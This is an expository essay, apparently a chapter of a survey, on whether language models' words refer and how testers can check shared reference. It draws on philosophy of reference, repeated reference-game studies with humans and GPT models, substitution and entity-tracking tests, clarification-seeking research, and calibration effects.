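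Mandelkern and Linzen compare two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". In one, ants happen to leave a trail in the shape of these words. In the other, a friend called Luke sends it as a text message after reading an article that contained only that sentence. The ants have not said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this. Luke has therefore referred to Peano without knowing anything true about him. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that a language model may be more like Luke than like the ants, because it learned the name from people who used it to refer to Peano. They claim only that such a history may be enough for the model to refer to him too.

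A chatbot has learned the name "John Williams" from texts about two different men, so its use of the name has two histories. When a person uses the name, we would normally say that their intention determines which history counts. If a chatbot has no intentions, something else about the conversation has to determine it, such as an earlier mention of *Star Wars*.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, makes the strongest objection to relying on history alone. To explain why "water" refers to one thing and not another, we need to find a difference between the two. History explains why "water" refers to H2O and not XYZ, because only H2O was present when people on Earth learned and used the word. But it does not explain why "water" refers to H2O and not oxygen. Every sample of water contained oxygen, so the word's history involves both.

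Deferring to chemists, an option Ostertag considers, does not by itself settle what "water" refers to, because chemists use the word in different ways. In scientific work they use it only for pure H2O, but a chemist who asks for more warm water to heat a reaction will accept ordinary water, and one who is studying the effects of isotopes may need something more specific. Someone who defers to chemists would have to defer to the right uses, and it is hard to see how they could do that without beliefs or intentions about what they mean. Kripke's account relies on an intention to keep the same referent as well as on history, but whether language models have such intentions is an open question.

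This objection shows that history alone does not settle what a word refers to, but it applies to human words as much as to a model's. One possible repair is to say that a word refers to whichever thing in its history best fits how speakers use it. Both people and chatbots say that water is a liquid at room temperature and contains hydrogen, which would be false if "water" meant oxygen. This repair gives up the claim that history is sufficient, but it does not obviously exclude language models. Ostertag also accepts that models' words could refer if models had the right intentions, or if such intentions turned out to be unnecessary, as some philosophers believe.

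Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that the argument covers only names and words for natural kinds. A word like "democracy" has a history of use, but no obvious object at the start of it. "Here" normally refers to the speaker's location, and it is unclear where a language model is. They also hold that people, not words, refer to things, so a system without communicative intentions cannot refer at all.

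However, Baggio and Murphy recognise a problem with denying that a model's words are about anything. If "Peano" in a chatbot's biography does not refer to Peano, we cannot straightforwardly call the biography's claims about him true or false. Every score in the earlier sections depends on judging claims this way. Baggio and Murphy suggest that the characters a model plays, not the model itself, might count as members of our linguistic community. A tester can also score a reply by what it means to its readers, without deciding who or what refers.

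### What agreement in use can establish

If history helps to fix reference, a complete record of a system's behaviour could still leave open what its words refer to. Suppose that companies on Earth and Twin Earth train two identical networks in the same way, on texts that match character for character and never mention the chemistry of water. The networks will have the same weights, and they will give the same replies if sampling selects the same tokens. On Putnam's view, "water" would refer to H2O in the Earth network's replies and to XYZ in the Twin Earth network's.

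Reading the activations would not help, because they would match too. *External Reference and Residual Magic* states that, on Putnam's view, no internal arrangement of a system, computational or neural, can determine what its words refer to. A tester who wanted to know which liquid a network's "water" referred to would have to find out where its training texts came from.

Chatbots learned ordinary words such as "rabbit" and "water" from text written by people on Earth. On a causal account, testers can therefore reasonably start by assuming that these words refer to the same things for a chatbot as they do for us, if they refer at all. This assumption is weakest for names that several people share. It also doesn't cover names that the tester and the system invent during a conversation, but the transcript contains the whole history of those names.

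A tester can measure agreement in use, which is how often the system and the tester apply a word to the same things across many contexts. For "John Williams", the tester might ask about recordings, teachers and film scores, have the system choose from photographs, and check whether "he" still refers to the same man several messages later. Experiments with repeated reference games measure this agreement systematically.

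Choosing contexts that would expose likely misunderstandings matters more than testing many contexts. One question about who wrote the music for *Star Wars* would reveal more than a hundred questions with the same answer for both musicians. Similarly, a tester would learn more about what the system means by "rabbit" by asking about a brown rabbit with a white foot than by showing it another hundred white rabbits.

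No set of questions can rule out a permutation, just as no set of choices can prove that a particular credence produced them. For most practical purposes this does not matter, because a permutation leaves every sentence true in the same circumstances. A user who asks for a recording by the guitarist will get the right one on either interpretation. If the system confused the two musicians, the user would get the wrong recording, and a tester can detect that kind of error.

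## Testing shared reference with repeated reference games

In a reference game, one player describes an object and another tries to pick it out from a set of similar ones. If the same objects come up several times, researchers can see whether the players develop their own way of referring to them. Psychologists have used such games to study people since the 1960s, and AI researchers now use them to test language models that can process images.

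### How people play

The classic version appears in *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986). Pairs of students sat with an opaque screen between them. Each student had the same 12 cards showing tangrams, abstract figures made from simple geometric shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange their own cards the same way. They could talk freely. Each pair did this six times, with the figures in a new order each time.

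Tangrams have no standard names, so the players have to find descriptions that work for both of them. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs describe this as a joint process in which the director offers a phrase and the matcher accepts it, asks about it or suggests something else. The players move on once both believe the matcher has understood. They try to keep their combined effort low, so a director may start with a rough phrase and let the matcher ask for more detail.

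*Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games* (Hawkins, Frank and Goodman, 2019) analysed a larger online version with 83 pairs. In each of 72 trials, the computer highlighted one of 12 tangrams on the director's screen. The director described it in a chat box, the matcher clicked on a figure, and both then learned whether the choice was right. Every figure was the target once in each of six blocks, and the computer shuffled the grid before each trial so that players could not refer to a figure by its position.

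People's descriptions get much shorter as they play. Hawkins and colleagues cite a 1964 experiment in which "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" gradually became "martini". In their own data, whole phrases tended to drop out, leaving mainly words such as nouns and adjectives. Words that distinguished a figure from the others early on were more likely to remain. The share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first block to 4% in the last. Directors shortened their next description of a figure less after a wrong pick than after a correct one, so practice alone is a poor explanation for the shortening.

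In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called the result a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between particular partners about how to see and name an object. They found only a 10% chance that people in two different conversations would choose the same terms for a common object. According to Hawkins and colleagues, earlier experiments showed that the short labels do not carry over when a new matcher joins the game.

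### Measuring success, effort and shared wording

Success is the share of targets that the matcher picks correctly. Turns to success is the number of messages the players exchange before a correct pick. Description length is the number of words, sometimes excluding function words like "the" and "with". Shared wording is harder to define, and studies measure it in different ways.

Let $A$ be the content words in a pair's previous description of an object and $B$ those in the current one. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, calculate how much of the current description is old (LVLMs are large vision-language models):

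$$\text{Overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|B|}$$

Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, use the Jaccard similarity instead, which divides by all the different words in the two descriptions:

$$\text{Jaccard} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If "tall dancer leaping left" becomes "dancer leaping", the overlap is 2/2, or 1, but the Jaccard similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. The Jaccard score falls when a pair drops words, as people do when they form a pact. A tester therefore can't compare overlap figures from different studies without checking which formula each study used.

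Evaluators also need to read overlap together with length. A director who repeats the same long description gets a perfect overlap score without becoming more efficient, while one who invents a new short label each time gets a low score despite being brief.

### Pseudo-dyads

A pair can succeed without forming a pact. If a director lists every visible feature of a figure, a stranger can find it as easily as an old partner can. Shared wording can be equally misleading, because any two people describing a green crown are likely to say "green" and "crown". Two copies of the same language model are even more likely to choose the same words, since they have the same weights. Metzing and Brennan (2003), in *When conceptual pacts are broken*, separate two explanations for the reuse of an expression: it may have become associated with the object, or it may belong to an agreement with a particular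 partner. (Even a genuine pact would not answer Quine's question about whether a label refers to a whole figure or to its undetached parts.)

*Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses artificial pairs, called pseudo-dyads, to tell these cases apart. A pseudo-dyad combines rounds from two real pairs in which the players described the same target at a similar point in their games. Both players in a pseudo-dyad have experience with the target, but not with each other. Suppose one pair has settled on "the batman" for a figure and another pair calls the same figure "arms-up guy". The players in each real pair share a label, but those in a pseudo-dyad made from the two pairs do not. If shared wording depends on a history with a particular partner, it should be much more common in real pairs than in pseudo-dyads. If it comes from the picture and the speakers' general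 vocabulary, it should be about equally common in both.

The matching has to be close, because players' descriptions change during a game. Wang and colleagues always required matched rounds to have the same target and be at most two rounds apart in position. They also tried to match the number of turns and whether the guess succeeded, but relaxed these conditions when no match was available. This gave them 21 human pseudo-dyads with 204 rounds and 20 artificial pairings of AI agents with 238 rounds.

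### GPT-5 pairs compared with human pairs

Wang and colleagues' June 2026 study took its human data from the KTH Tangrams corpus, which contains spoken games played by 42 pairs. Both players see a board with 20 coloured pieces. One describes the highlighted piece and the other guesses which it is. A correct guess earns a point, after which the piece moves to a new place and the players swap roles. A wrong guess loses two points, and the round continues until the guesser finds the piece.

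The researchers had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a similar game with board images from one of the human sessions. Because the agents could not click, each piece carried a two-letter label for the guesser to report to the program running the game. A session ended as soon as the player describing the piece revealed its label. The agents kept the full history of messages and images and were not told to be brief. Wang and colleagues had also tried Llama 3.2 Vision, which scored only 18.75% on a test of recognising the labels, and GPT-4o, which often revealed the label.

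| | Human pairs | GPT-5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 42 | 45 |
| Rounds | 3,288 | 905 |
| Success | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Turns to success, first 20 rounds | 3.93 | 2.03 |
| Turns to success, whole session | 2.56 | 2.03 |
| Content words late in the session, as a share of the starting level | about 30% | about 90% |
| Words in first and second descriptions of a piece | 29.0, then 15.3 | 71.7, then 69.1 |

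GPT-5 needed fewer turns than people because it put more into each one, averaging about 59 tokens per message compared with 7 for people. One agent described a piece as a lime-green, three-pronged crown on a wide, low rectangle with a notch, where people might have used a nickname. GPT-5 also became less reliable as the game went on. Its odds of failure roughly tripled with each increase of one standard deviation in the round number.

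To measure shared wording, Wang and colleagues looked for expressions that both players had used, grouping close variants such as "the angular piece" and "angular shape". They then calculated the share of each player's turns that contained any of these expressions. For people, the odds that a turn contained shared wording were 6.85 times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-dyads. About one turn in five contained it in real human pairs, so odds 6.85 times lower would correspond to about one turn in 28. GPT-5 showed no clear difference. Its average share was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in pseudo-dyads, and the estimated odds ratio was 1.26, with a 95% interval from 0.99 to 1.61.

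The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence than it appears because the measure is already near its maximum. A message counts as shared if it contains even one shared expression, so longer messages are more likely to count. Suppose a seven-token stretch has a 40% chance of containing a shared expression when the players have a history together and a 30% chance when they do not. In messages eight times as long, these chances rise to about 98% and 94% if the stretches are independent, so even a substantial effect of history would be hard to detect.

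Real GPT-5 pairs did score modestly above the pseudo-dyads in the middle of their games on a second measure, which counts how often shared expressions occur in each round relative to the pair's busiest round. Wang and colleagues conclude that history contributes only marginally. The steady length of GPT-5's descriptions is stronger evidence that it did not form human-like pacts.

The size of the human effect is also uncertain. Real human pairs played an average of 78 rounds, while their pseudo-dyads contained about ten. An expression counts as shared only after both players have used it, so longer games gave players more chances to share expressions. This may account for part of the 6.85, although the pseudo-dyads had almost no shared labels, which fits the older finding that different pairs choose different words.

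GPT-5's sessions were much shorter than the human ones because all 45 ended when an agent revealed a label. On average, an agent pair gave 1.72 descriptions of each piece it encountered, compared with 3.93 for people. GPT-5 might have shortened its descriptions more in longer sessions, but by the second mention people had already cut theirs by 47.3%, while GPT-5 had cut its by only 3.6%.

The agents also had no reason to save words. People could talk at length too, but speaking takes effort, and their sessions lasted 15 minutes. Wang and colleagues argue that the agents' lack of a reason to be brief can explain why GPT-5's descriptions were long, but not why real pairs and pseudo-dyads did not differ. Because length affects their main measure, this lack may help explain both. They also tested only one model on one sequence of boards, so their results do not show how common the pattern is.

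### Understanding short labels and producing them

Showing a label to a newcomer tests more directly whether it depends on history. Hua and Artzi (2024) did something close to this in *Talk Less, Interact Better*, using 54 recorded games in which people described four similar photographs six times each. They gave the descriptions to models and asked which photograph each one referred to.

Without the game's history of descriptions, guesses and feedback, GPT-4's accuracy fell slightly, from 87.5% to 83.8%, as the human descriptions got shorter. With that history, it eventually reached 100%. Claude 3 Opus also reached 100% with the history, but stayed below 60% without it. The models could therefore use a shared history to interpret descriptions that were less clear on their own.

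However, they may have done so without looking at the photographs. Each photograph kept the same letter throughout the game, so a model could learn that "kites" meant B. When Hua and Artzi shuffled the photographs and letters before each trial, GPT-4's score rose only from 88.9% to 91.2%, which was not a statistically clear improvement.

None of the five models tested became a more efficient director without special instructions. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus wrote longer descriptions as the game went on. The open models IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5 mostly repeated their first descriptions.

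Hua and Artzi then made the instructions more explicit in stages. When they advised the models to give only as much information as the listener needed, GPT-4 and Claude shortened their descriptions somewhat but kept introducing new words. Telling the models to make each message shorter reduced length more, and Gemini complied as well, but the models still introduced new words. The three models behaved like people only when the instructions also told them to reuse words from earlier messages and keep using the shortest version that worked.

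The study tracked these changes with a word novelty rate, which counts added and substituted words relative to message length. Deletions don't raise the score, so shortening "tall dancer leaping left" to "dancer leaping" scores zero. This makes the rate a better fit for the human pattern than Jaccard similarity.

Somewhat newer models had similar trouble. *TRACE* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhao and Conwell in which GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash played a tangram game. Human pairs improved from 78% to 96% over six rounds, but pairs of agents did not form comparable conventions.

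### Training models to form conventions

Two studies in 2025 tested whether training could produce the missing behaviour. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, August 2025) used scripts from 2,000 television episodes, in which characters often introduce something with a long phrase and later refer to it with a shorter one. A program found these references and turned them into about 21,000 pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. About half of the pairs trained models to prefer the short phrase for a later mention, and the rest trained them to prefer the full phrase for a first mention, so that they would not use a shorthand nobody could understand yet. The models also learned to produce a special marker before referring to something again.

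Hua and colleagues tested the trained models on a game that needs no images, so a tester who can only exchange text can use it. The director must describe one of four everyday objects, such as a dustpan, without naming it, and each object comes up six times. The trained models shortened their descriptions by up to 26% during a game, and the listener, GPT-4o-mini, became more accurate. The training material contained no reference games, so the models had learned something more general than how to play this one.

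In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (October 2025), Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues trained models without any new human examples. One copy of Gemma 3 12B wrote four possible descriptions of a target, and another model guessed the target from each. The training then favoured the shortest description that worked. For example, if descriptions of 12, 8 and 5 words succeeded and one of 3 words failed, the model learned to prefer the 5-word description to the other three. This rule doesn't compare a description with earlier ones, but it is enough to produce gradual shortening, because a listener who has already seen longer descriptions can identify the target from a shorter one.

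The trained model then played with people who had not interacted with it before. With photographs, its descriptions became 41% shorter over a game while success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. By the fourth repetition, people also responded 52% faster to descriptions of photographs and 35% faster to descriptions of tangrams, though some of that gain may be because they had less to read.

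The training rule had to reward both success and brevity. When Vaduguru and colleagues rewarded only success, messages grew 7% longer during the game. When they rewarded only brevity, a simulated listener's accuracy on photographs dropped almost to chance. This suggests that ordinary models keep writing long descriptions largely because their training does little to reward shorter ones. The results do not show that the shorter labels depend on a particular partner, since neither training study compared real pairs with pseudo-dyads.

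People vary more in these games than the averages suggest. In their text-only game, Hua and colleagues excluded 35.5% of the human directors because their wording kept changing. Some had wrongly concluded that they were supposed to vary it. Vaduguru and colleagues also found human directors who kept giving long, changing descriptions, which listeners took longer to respond to. A model that fails to form a pact therefore differs from most, but not all, of the people in these experiments.

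### People playing with models

Zeng, Li and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 in every combination of roles. The director had 12 pictures of baskets in a set order, and the matcher had to reproduce that order over four rounds. The study included 32 human pairs, 18 pairs of GPT-5.2 agents and 39 mixed pairs.

Human pairs improved from 80% accuracy to over 90% and used fewer words each round. GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77% without using fewer words. The mixed pairs did worse. When GPT-5.2 directed a person, accuracy started at 85% and dropped by an average of 15 points per round. When a person directed GPT-5.2, accuracy started lower than in any other pairing and did not improve, even though they exchanged far more words than human pairs did. Some people who asked GPT-5.2 to clarify a description appeared to give up.

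These figures reflect more than reference. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, which lowered accuracy even if the matcher understood every description. GPT-5.2 also ran with its reasoning setting at "none". With reasoning on, accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%, but Zeng and colleagues ran each of these conditions at most twice.

Jones and colleagues got quite different results with GPT-5. Players took turns describing ten tangrams, each of which appeared once per block for five blocks, and got feedback after every choice. People did not know whether their partner was human.

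| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy, later blocks | Words per description, last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two GPT-5 agents | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Shared vocabulary does not easily explain the agents' improvement. Two copies of GPT-5 had the same vocabulary in the first block, when they got only 56% right, so the history of the game must have helped them. But this does not show that their descriptions were partner-specific. The feedback showed each agent which figure a description referred to, and the agent might have understood a third copy of GPT-5 just as well. Switching partners halfway through the game would test this.

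People and GPT-5 also described the figures differently. Human pairs relied mostly on analogies, such as "the ice skater", in 68% of their descriptions, while pairs of GPT-5 agents did so in 5% and used at least some geometry in the rest. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use analogies and to keep its descriptions short, especially later in the game. Mixed pairs then wrote descriptions about as short as those of human pairs and became somewhat more accurate. They were still less accurate than human pairs and shared less wording, so imitating the form of human descriptions was not enough to make the labels work for a human partner. Even so, 59% of the people who played with this version thought their partner was human.

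The two studies seem to disagree about whether pairs of models can coordinate. Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026), who include members of both teams, tried to find out why in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*. They ran 40 games between copies of GPT-5.2 or of GPT-5.5, the newest version at the time, and compared two kinds of prompt. One told the models in general terms to be concise but informative, and the other told them to track their earlier descriptions and keep shortening them.

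With the general advice, the pairs used an average of 1,251 words per round for GPT-5.2 and 710 for GPT-5.5. Explicit instructions reduced these word counts by 62.8% and 75.6%. GPT-5.5's descriptions of the 12 baskets then fell from 59 words in total in the first round to 33 in the last, or fewer than three words per basket. Every word in the last round came from the previous round's descriptions, and accuracy was 97.5%. GPT-5.2's descriptions also became short, but its accuracy in the last round was 92.5%. Some of its labels may have been too vague, since "dark round basket" can fit several baskets in a crowded set.

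The prompts differed in other ways, including the format of the replies, so the instruction to shorten may not account for the whole difference. But a tester who tried only one of the two prompts could easily reach the wrong conclusion about what GPT-5.5 can do. Accuracy was high under both prompts, unlike in the earlier basket study, possibly because the models could now see the images from previous rounds. The earlier study withheld those images, and a model would struggle to build on a shared history without seeing what its earlier descriptions referred to.

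A human tester who plays the game can also influence the result. Zeng, Paige and colleagues cite an experiment by Poelitz and colleagues in which people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1. People were more likely to adopt the model's expressions than the model was to adopt theirs. Shared wording may therefore come mostly from the person adapting to the model. To avoid this, the tester can choose labels in advance, keep to them throughout the game and count how often the system adopts them. Giving the system the same labels in a new conversation would then show whether it needs the shared history to understand them.

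## Checking that a term keeps the same referent

In a reference game, the tester chooses the objects and can see which one the system picks. Reference is harder to check in ordinary questions because the names were in use before the test and the tester can rarely point to what they refer to. The tester can instead replace a name with another expression for the same thing, change the facts about an object during the conversation, or have the system apply a term to new cases.

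### Substituting one name for another

In a substitution test, the tester asks the same question using two expressions for the same thing and compares the answers. The test also needs a control pair with different referents, because otherwise a chatbot that gave 1932 as the birth year of every musician would pass.

| Pair | Expressions | Correct birth years |
|---|---|---|
| Same referent | "the film composer John Williams", "the composer of the *Star Wars* scores" | 1932, 1932 |
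| Different referents | "the film composer John Williams", "the classical guitarist John Williams" | 1932, 1941 |

The control works only if the question has different answers for the two referents. "Is he a musician?" wouldn't work, because the answer is yes for both men. The tester should also avoid questions about what people believe. A fan may think that John Williams was born in 1930 but have no opinion about when the composer of the *Star Wars* scores was born, because the fan doesn't know they are the same man.

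In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) ran a substitution test on 13 models. They asked about each of 14,672 facts using the title of the subject's Wikipedia article and then other names that Wikipedia redirects to that article. This gave 15,888 pairs of questions in which both questions had the same right answer. The small open model Pythia-12B said that David Guetta was a DJ but that Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, was an actor. Sometimes a model did better with the less standard name. Pythia-12B gave the wrong sport for the footballer José García Castro but the right one for his nickname, Pepillo II.

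All 13 models got some facts right under one name and wrong under another. They did best with changes in spelling, punctuation or accents, and worst with aliases and abbreviations. Larger models were often more consistent. The only closed model was GPT-4o-mini, so the results may not hold for today's leading systems. The study also counted two wrong answers as consistent even when they differed, so a tester interested in reference should compare the answers themselves.

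A failed substitution does not show that the two names have different referents for the system. Someone can know a lot about the morning star and the evening star without knowing that both are Venus, and a model may have learned about Guetta without learning the pseudonym. Nishida and colleagues removed alternative names that were also the main name of something else, so most of the failures they found are more likely to come from ignorance than from confusion between namesakes. They also found that accuracy depended on how common the particular name was and on how often the subject appeared in the training text under any name. This suggests that what a model learns under one name partly carries over to the subject's other names.

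To investigate a failure, the tester can first ask the system to describe Jack Back. If it describes a French producer of dance music but gets one fact wrong, it is probably referring to the right man. If it describes an actor's career, it may be referring to someone else or making things up. The tester can then state that Jack Back is Guetta and repeat the original question. A correct answer then is weaker evidence, because the system can combine the new information with other information it has about Guetta, even if it had not connected the name "Jack Back" to him before.

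### Tracking things that change

A tracking test checks whether the system can follow an object while its location or name changes. Suppose the tester writes the following over several messages:

1. The red case is in the hall and the blue case is in the office.
2. I've moved the red case to the office.
3. Let's call the red case "Box A" from now on.
4. I've moved the blue case to the hall.

The tester then asks where Box A is. The right answer is the office. A system that missed the first move or just repeated the last location mentioned would say the hall. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) distinguishes tracking an object from merely linking it to a fixed location, and notes that a test must include changes to reveal more than trivial ability.

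In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) gave people and models short stories in which characters carried objects from place to place. When people had to name an object's final location themselves, their accuracy fell from 87.2% on the simplest stories to 65.0% on the hardest they read, which had three objects moving between three locations. The versions of Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5 with about 70 billion parameters stayed close to 100% at every level, including one with four objects and four locations.

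People had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer, so the comparison does not show how well they would do with the text in front of them. But the result makes it unlikely that current models often lose track of a few objects in a short text. The models still did well when Drożdż and Heilbron replaced the objects with invented words or with things that did not belong in the scene, so they could not have relied on knowing where such objects are usually found.

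A wrong answer in text can understate what a model tracks. The smallest OLMo 2 model, before training to follow instructions, assigned a higher probability to the right location than to a wrong one in 88.5% of cases. After that training, it named the right location in only 55.3%. Naming a location is harder than choosing between two, which explains part of the gap. A tester with text-only access can ask both an open question and one that offers a choice of locations, to check whether the question format is causing the errors.

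### Defining a term and applying it

In an application test, the system defines a term and then has to use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model defined the concept, judged whether examples fitted it, produced its own examples under constraints, and edited examples to make them fit or stop fitting. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it, and then correctly judged that they did not.

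The study's argument starts from how exams work for people. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept, meaning a rule that sorts all its possible uses into valid and invalid. A "keystone" is a smallest set of questions $S$ that no person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. A system has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation $f$ passes the keystone but is still wrong:

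$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for every } x \in S, \quad \text{but } f \neq f^*$$

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the keystone. The models' definitions were right 94.2% of the time, and the table shows how the models did on the other tasks in those cases. The classification rate is twice the error rate, so guessing gives a rate of 1.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
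| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit examples | 0.40 | 40% |

The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, so a correct definition does not prove understanding even in people. It also complains that the study by Mancoridis and colleagues had no human baseline and that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. The first objection is strong, because the researchers argue that people who understand the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but without testing people they cannot say how often a person with a correct definition would fail. The complaint about doubling is only partly right, because the post halves all three rates in the table and the study had doubled only the first.

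Mancoridis and colleagues also tried requiring some correct classifications in addition to the definition. This only modestly improved their predictions of whether a model would get ten more classifications right. A tester should therefore be cautious about generalising from a few correct uses.

A system can misapply a term without using it to mean something else. For example, a model may use "slant rhyme" in its usual sense but get the sounds of the words wrong. To look for conflicting uses of a concept, Mancoridis and colleagues had models produce an example or a non-example, then asked in a separate query whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o's answer conflicted with what it had been asked to produce about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for the reasoning model o3-mini.

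Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended this check to 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when judging valid examples they had produced and 0.67 when judging invalid ones. When the models rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" correct and then answered it, they scored 0.40.

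A system can use a term consistently but differently from the tester. If it classifies "cat" and "hat" as a slant rhyme, it can produce that pair and approve it every time. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that the more self-consistent models also repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This association held across the ten models but not across concepts within a model, so it does not show that consistency causes mistakes. To test whether a system uses a term as people do, the tester needs examples that people have already classified.

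Recent studies help distinguish a lack of knowledge from difficulty applying it. *KLEAR* (2026) tested eight models on Korean questions at three levels of difficulty that required the same knowledge. For three Korean models, the share of failures caused by difficulty applying the knowledge rose from 37.3% at the easiest level to 76.9% at the hardest. Supplying the knowledge fixed most errors at the middle level, but even with it, accuracy at the hardest level ranged from 62.7% to 94.3%. A tester can likewise give the system a term's definition. If the errors remain, lacking the definition was not the main problem.

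The gap between knowing and applying also depends heavily on the test. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) asked models what characters in stories knew or believed, then asked questions that required using this information. On one set of stories, a Llama model answered 99.4% of the first kind of question correctly and 27.5% of the second. On another set, the gaps for the models tested ranged from −0.8 to 8.5 percentage points. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) also found that models noticed when a term appeared in the wrong context but sometimes rejected correct definitions.

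### Asking which referent the user means

If a question has two readings, the system can ask which one the user means. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) tested how often models take such steps to establish common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that people in a conversation share. They gave GPT-3.5 the start of human conversations about teaching, emotional support and charitable giving, and had it write the next message. Its messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain a clarifying question, a follow-up question or an acknowledgement. In the emotional support conversations, people asked for clarification in about 3% of messages and GPT-3.5 never did. Experiments with other models suggested that training on human preferences made these steps rarer.

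Real conversations show a similar pattern. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025), chatbots asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, and users did so in 6%. People playing the role of an assistant in another dataset asked equally rarely, so the low rate alone does not show a problem. But users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with chatbots, compared with only 3% with those people. The tasks also differed, so the chatbots' failure to ask may not explain the whole difference.

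The same study built a test from 1,740 real requests. Leading models of the time responded as the test required in only 23% of cases, less than the 33% expected from random choice. They nearly always behaved correctly when no question was needed, but asked a suitable question in only 2.2% of the cases that called for one. Shaikh and colleagues identified those cases with a predictor trained to estimate how users were likely to respond. Some of its classifications are debatable, since a direct answer to "What causes tailbone pain?" could be useful.

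Models may not ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. One was "Who is Ben Stone?", which could refer to several unrelated characters. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, but they sought clarification at most about 5% of the time when simply asked the question. Adding relevant documents made them ask even less often.

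The models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than the 60% to 80% suggests, because most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous. The models tested were older ones, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may ask for clarification more often. A tester can repeat the comparison on any chatbot by asking "When was John Williams born?" in one conversation and, in another, asking whether that question could be about more than one person.

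A system that does not ask is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a clarifying question costs the user $c$ in time and effort. If a share $m$ of users mean the better-known person, answering about that person straight away is worth $m$ on average, provided the system knows the facts. Asking first is worth $1-c$, so it pays only if

$$c < 1 - m$$

If a wrong guess counts as a loss of 1 and half of users mean the composer, asking a user which meaning they intend is worthwhile as long as the question itself causes a loss of no more than 0.5. If 90% of users mean the composer, that limit falls to 0.1.

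Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score whole conversations in a similar way in *One More Turn, Less Regret*. A simulated user has one of several possible meanings in mind, and the model earns a point for identifying it but loses points for the messages it sends and for unhelpful questions. The researchers kept only test questions whose wording was visibly ambiguous, whose possible referents were distinct and whose answer depended on the referent, and removed those where one referent was far more likely than the others. Models that identified the meaning about equally often could differ a lot in how efficiently they did so and in whether they stopped asking at the right time.

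Pronouns provide a simpler test. *It Depends* (2025) presents items such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, followed by the question "Why can it fly?" With only the owl and the drum, the system can use common sense to tell that "it" means the owl. With all three, "it" could also mean the helicopter, so the system should cover both or ask which one the user means.

A tester can also check whether the system accepts a question that confuses two referents. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) uses political questions that contain false assumptions and records whether models reject the assumption or go along with it. To test reference in the same way, a tester could ask, "When did the guitarist John Williams write the music for *Star Wars*?" A system that answers 1977 without correcting the question has accepted a description that confuses the guitarist with the composer.

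### How a mismatch distorts calibration

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions with 90% confidence each, and 90% of its answers are right on its own reading of the questions. In 20 of them, it takes a name to refer to someone other than the person the tester meant. The tester marks all 20 of those answers wrong. If it is also right on 90% of the other 80, its measured accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.72$$

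The chatbot now looks overconfident by 18 percentage points, and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.18 instead of 0. Its Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.234. Training it to lower its confidence in every answer would make it underconfident on the 80 questions it had understood.

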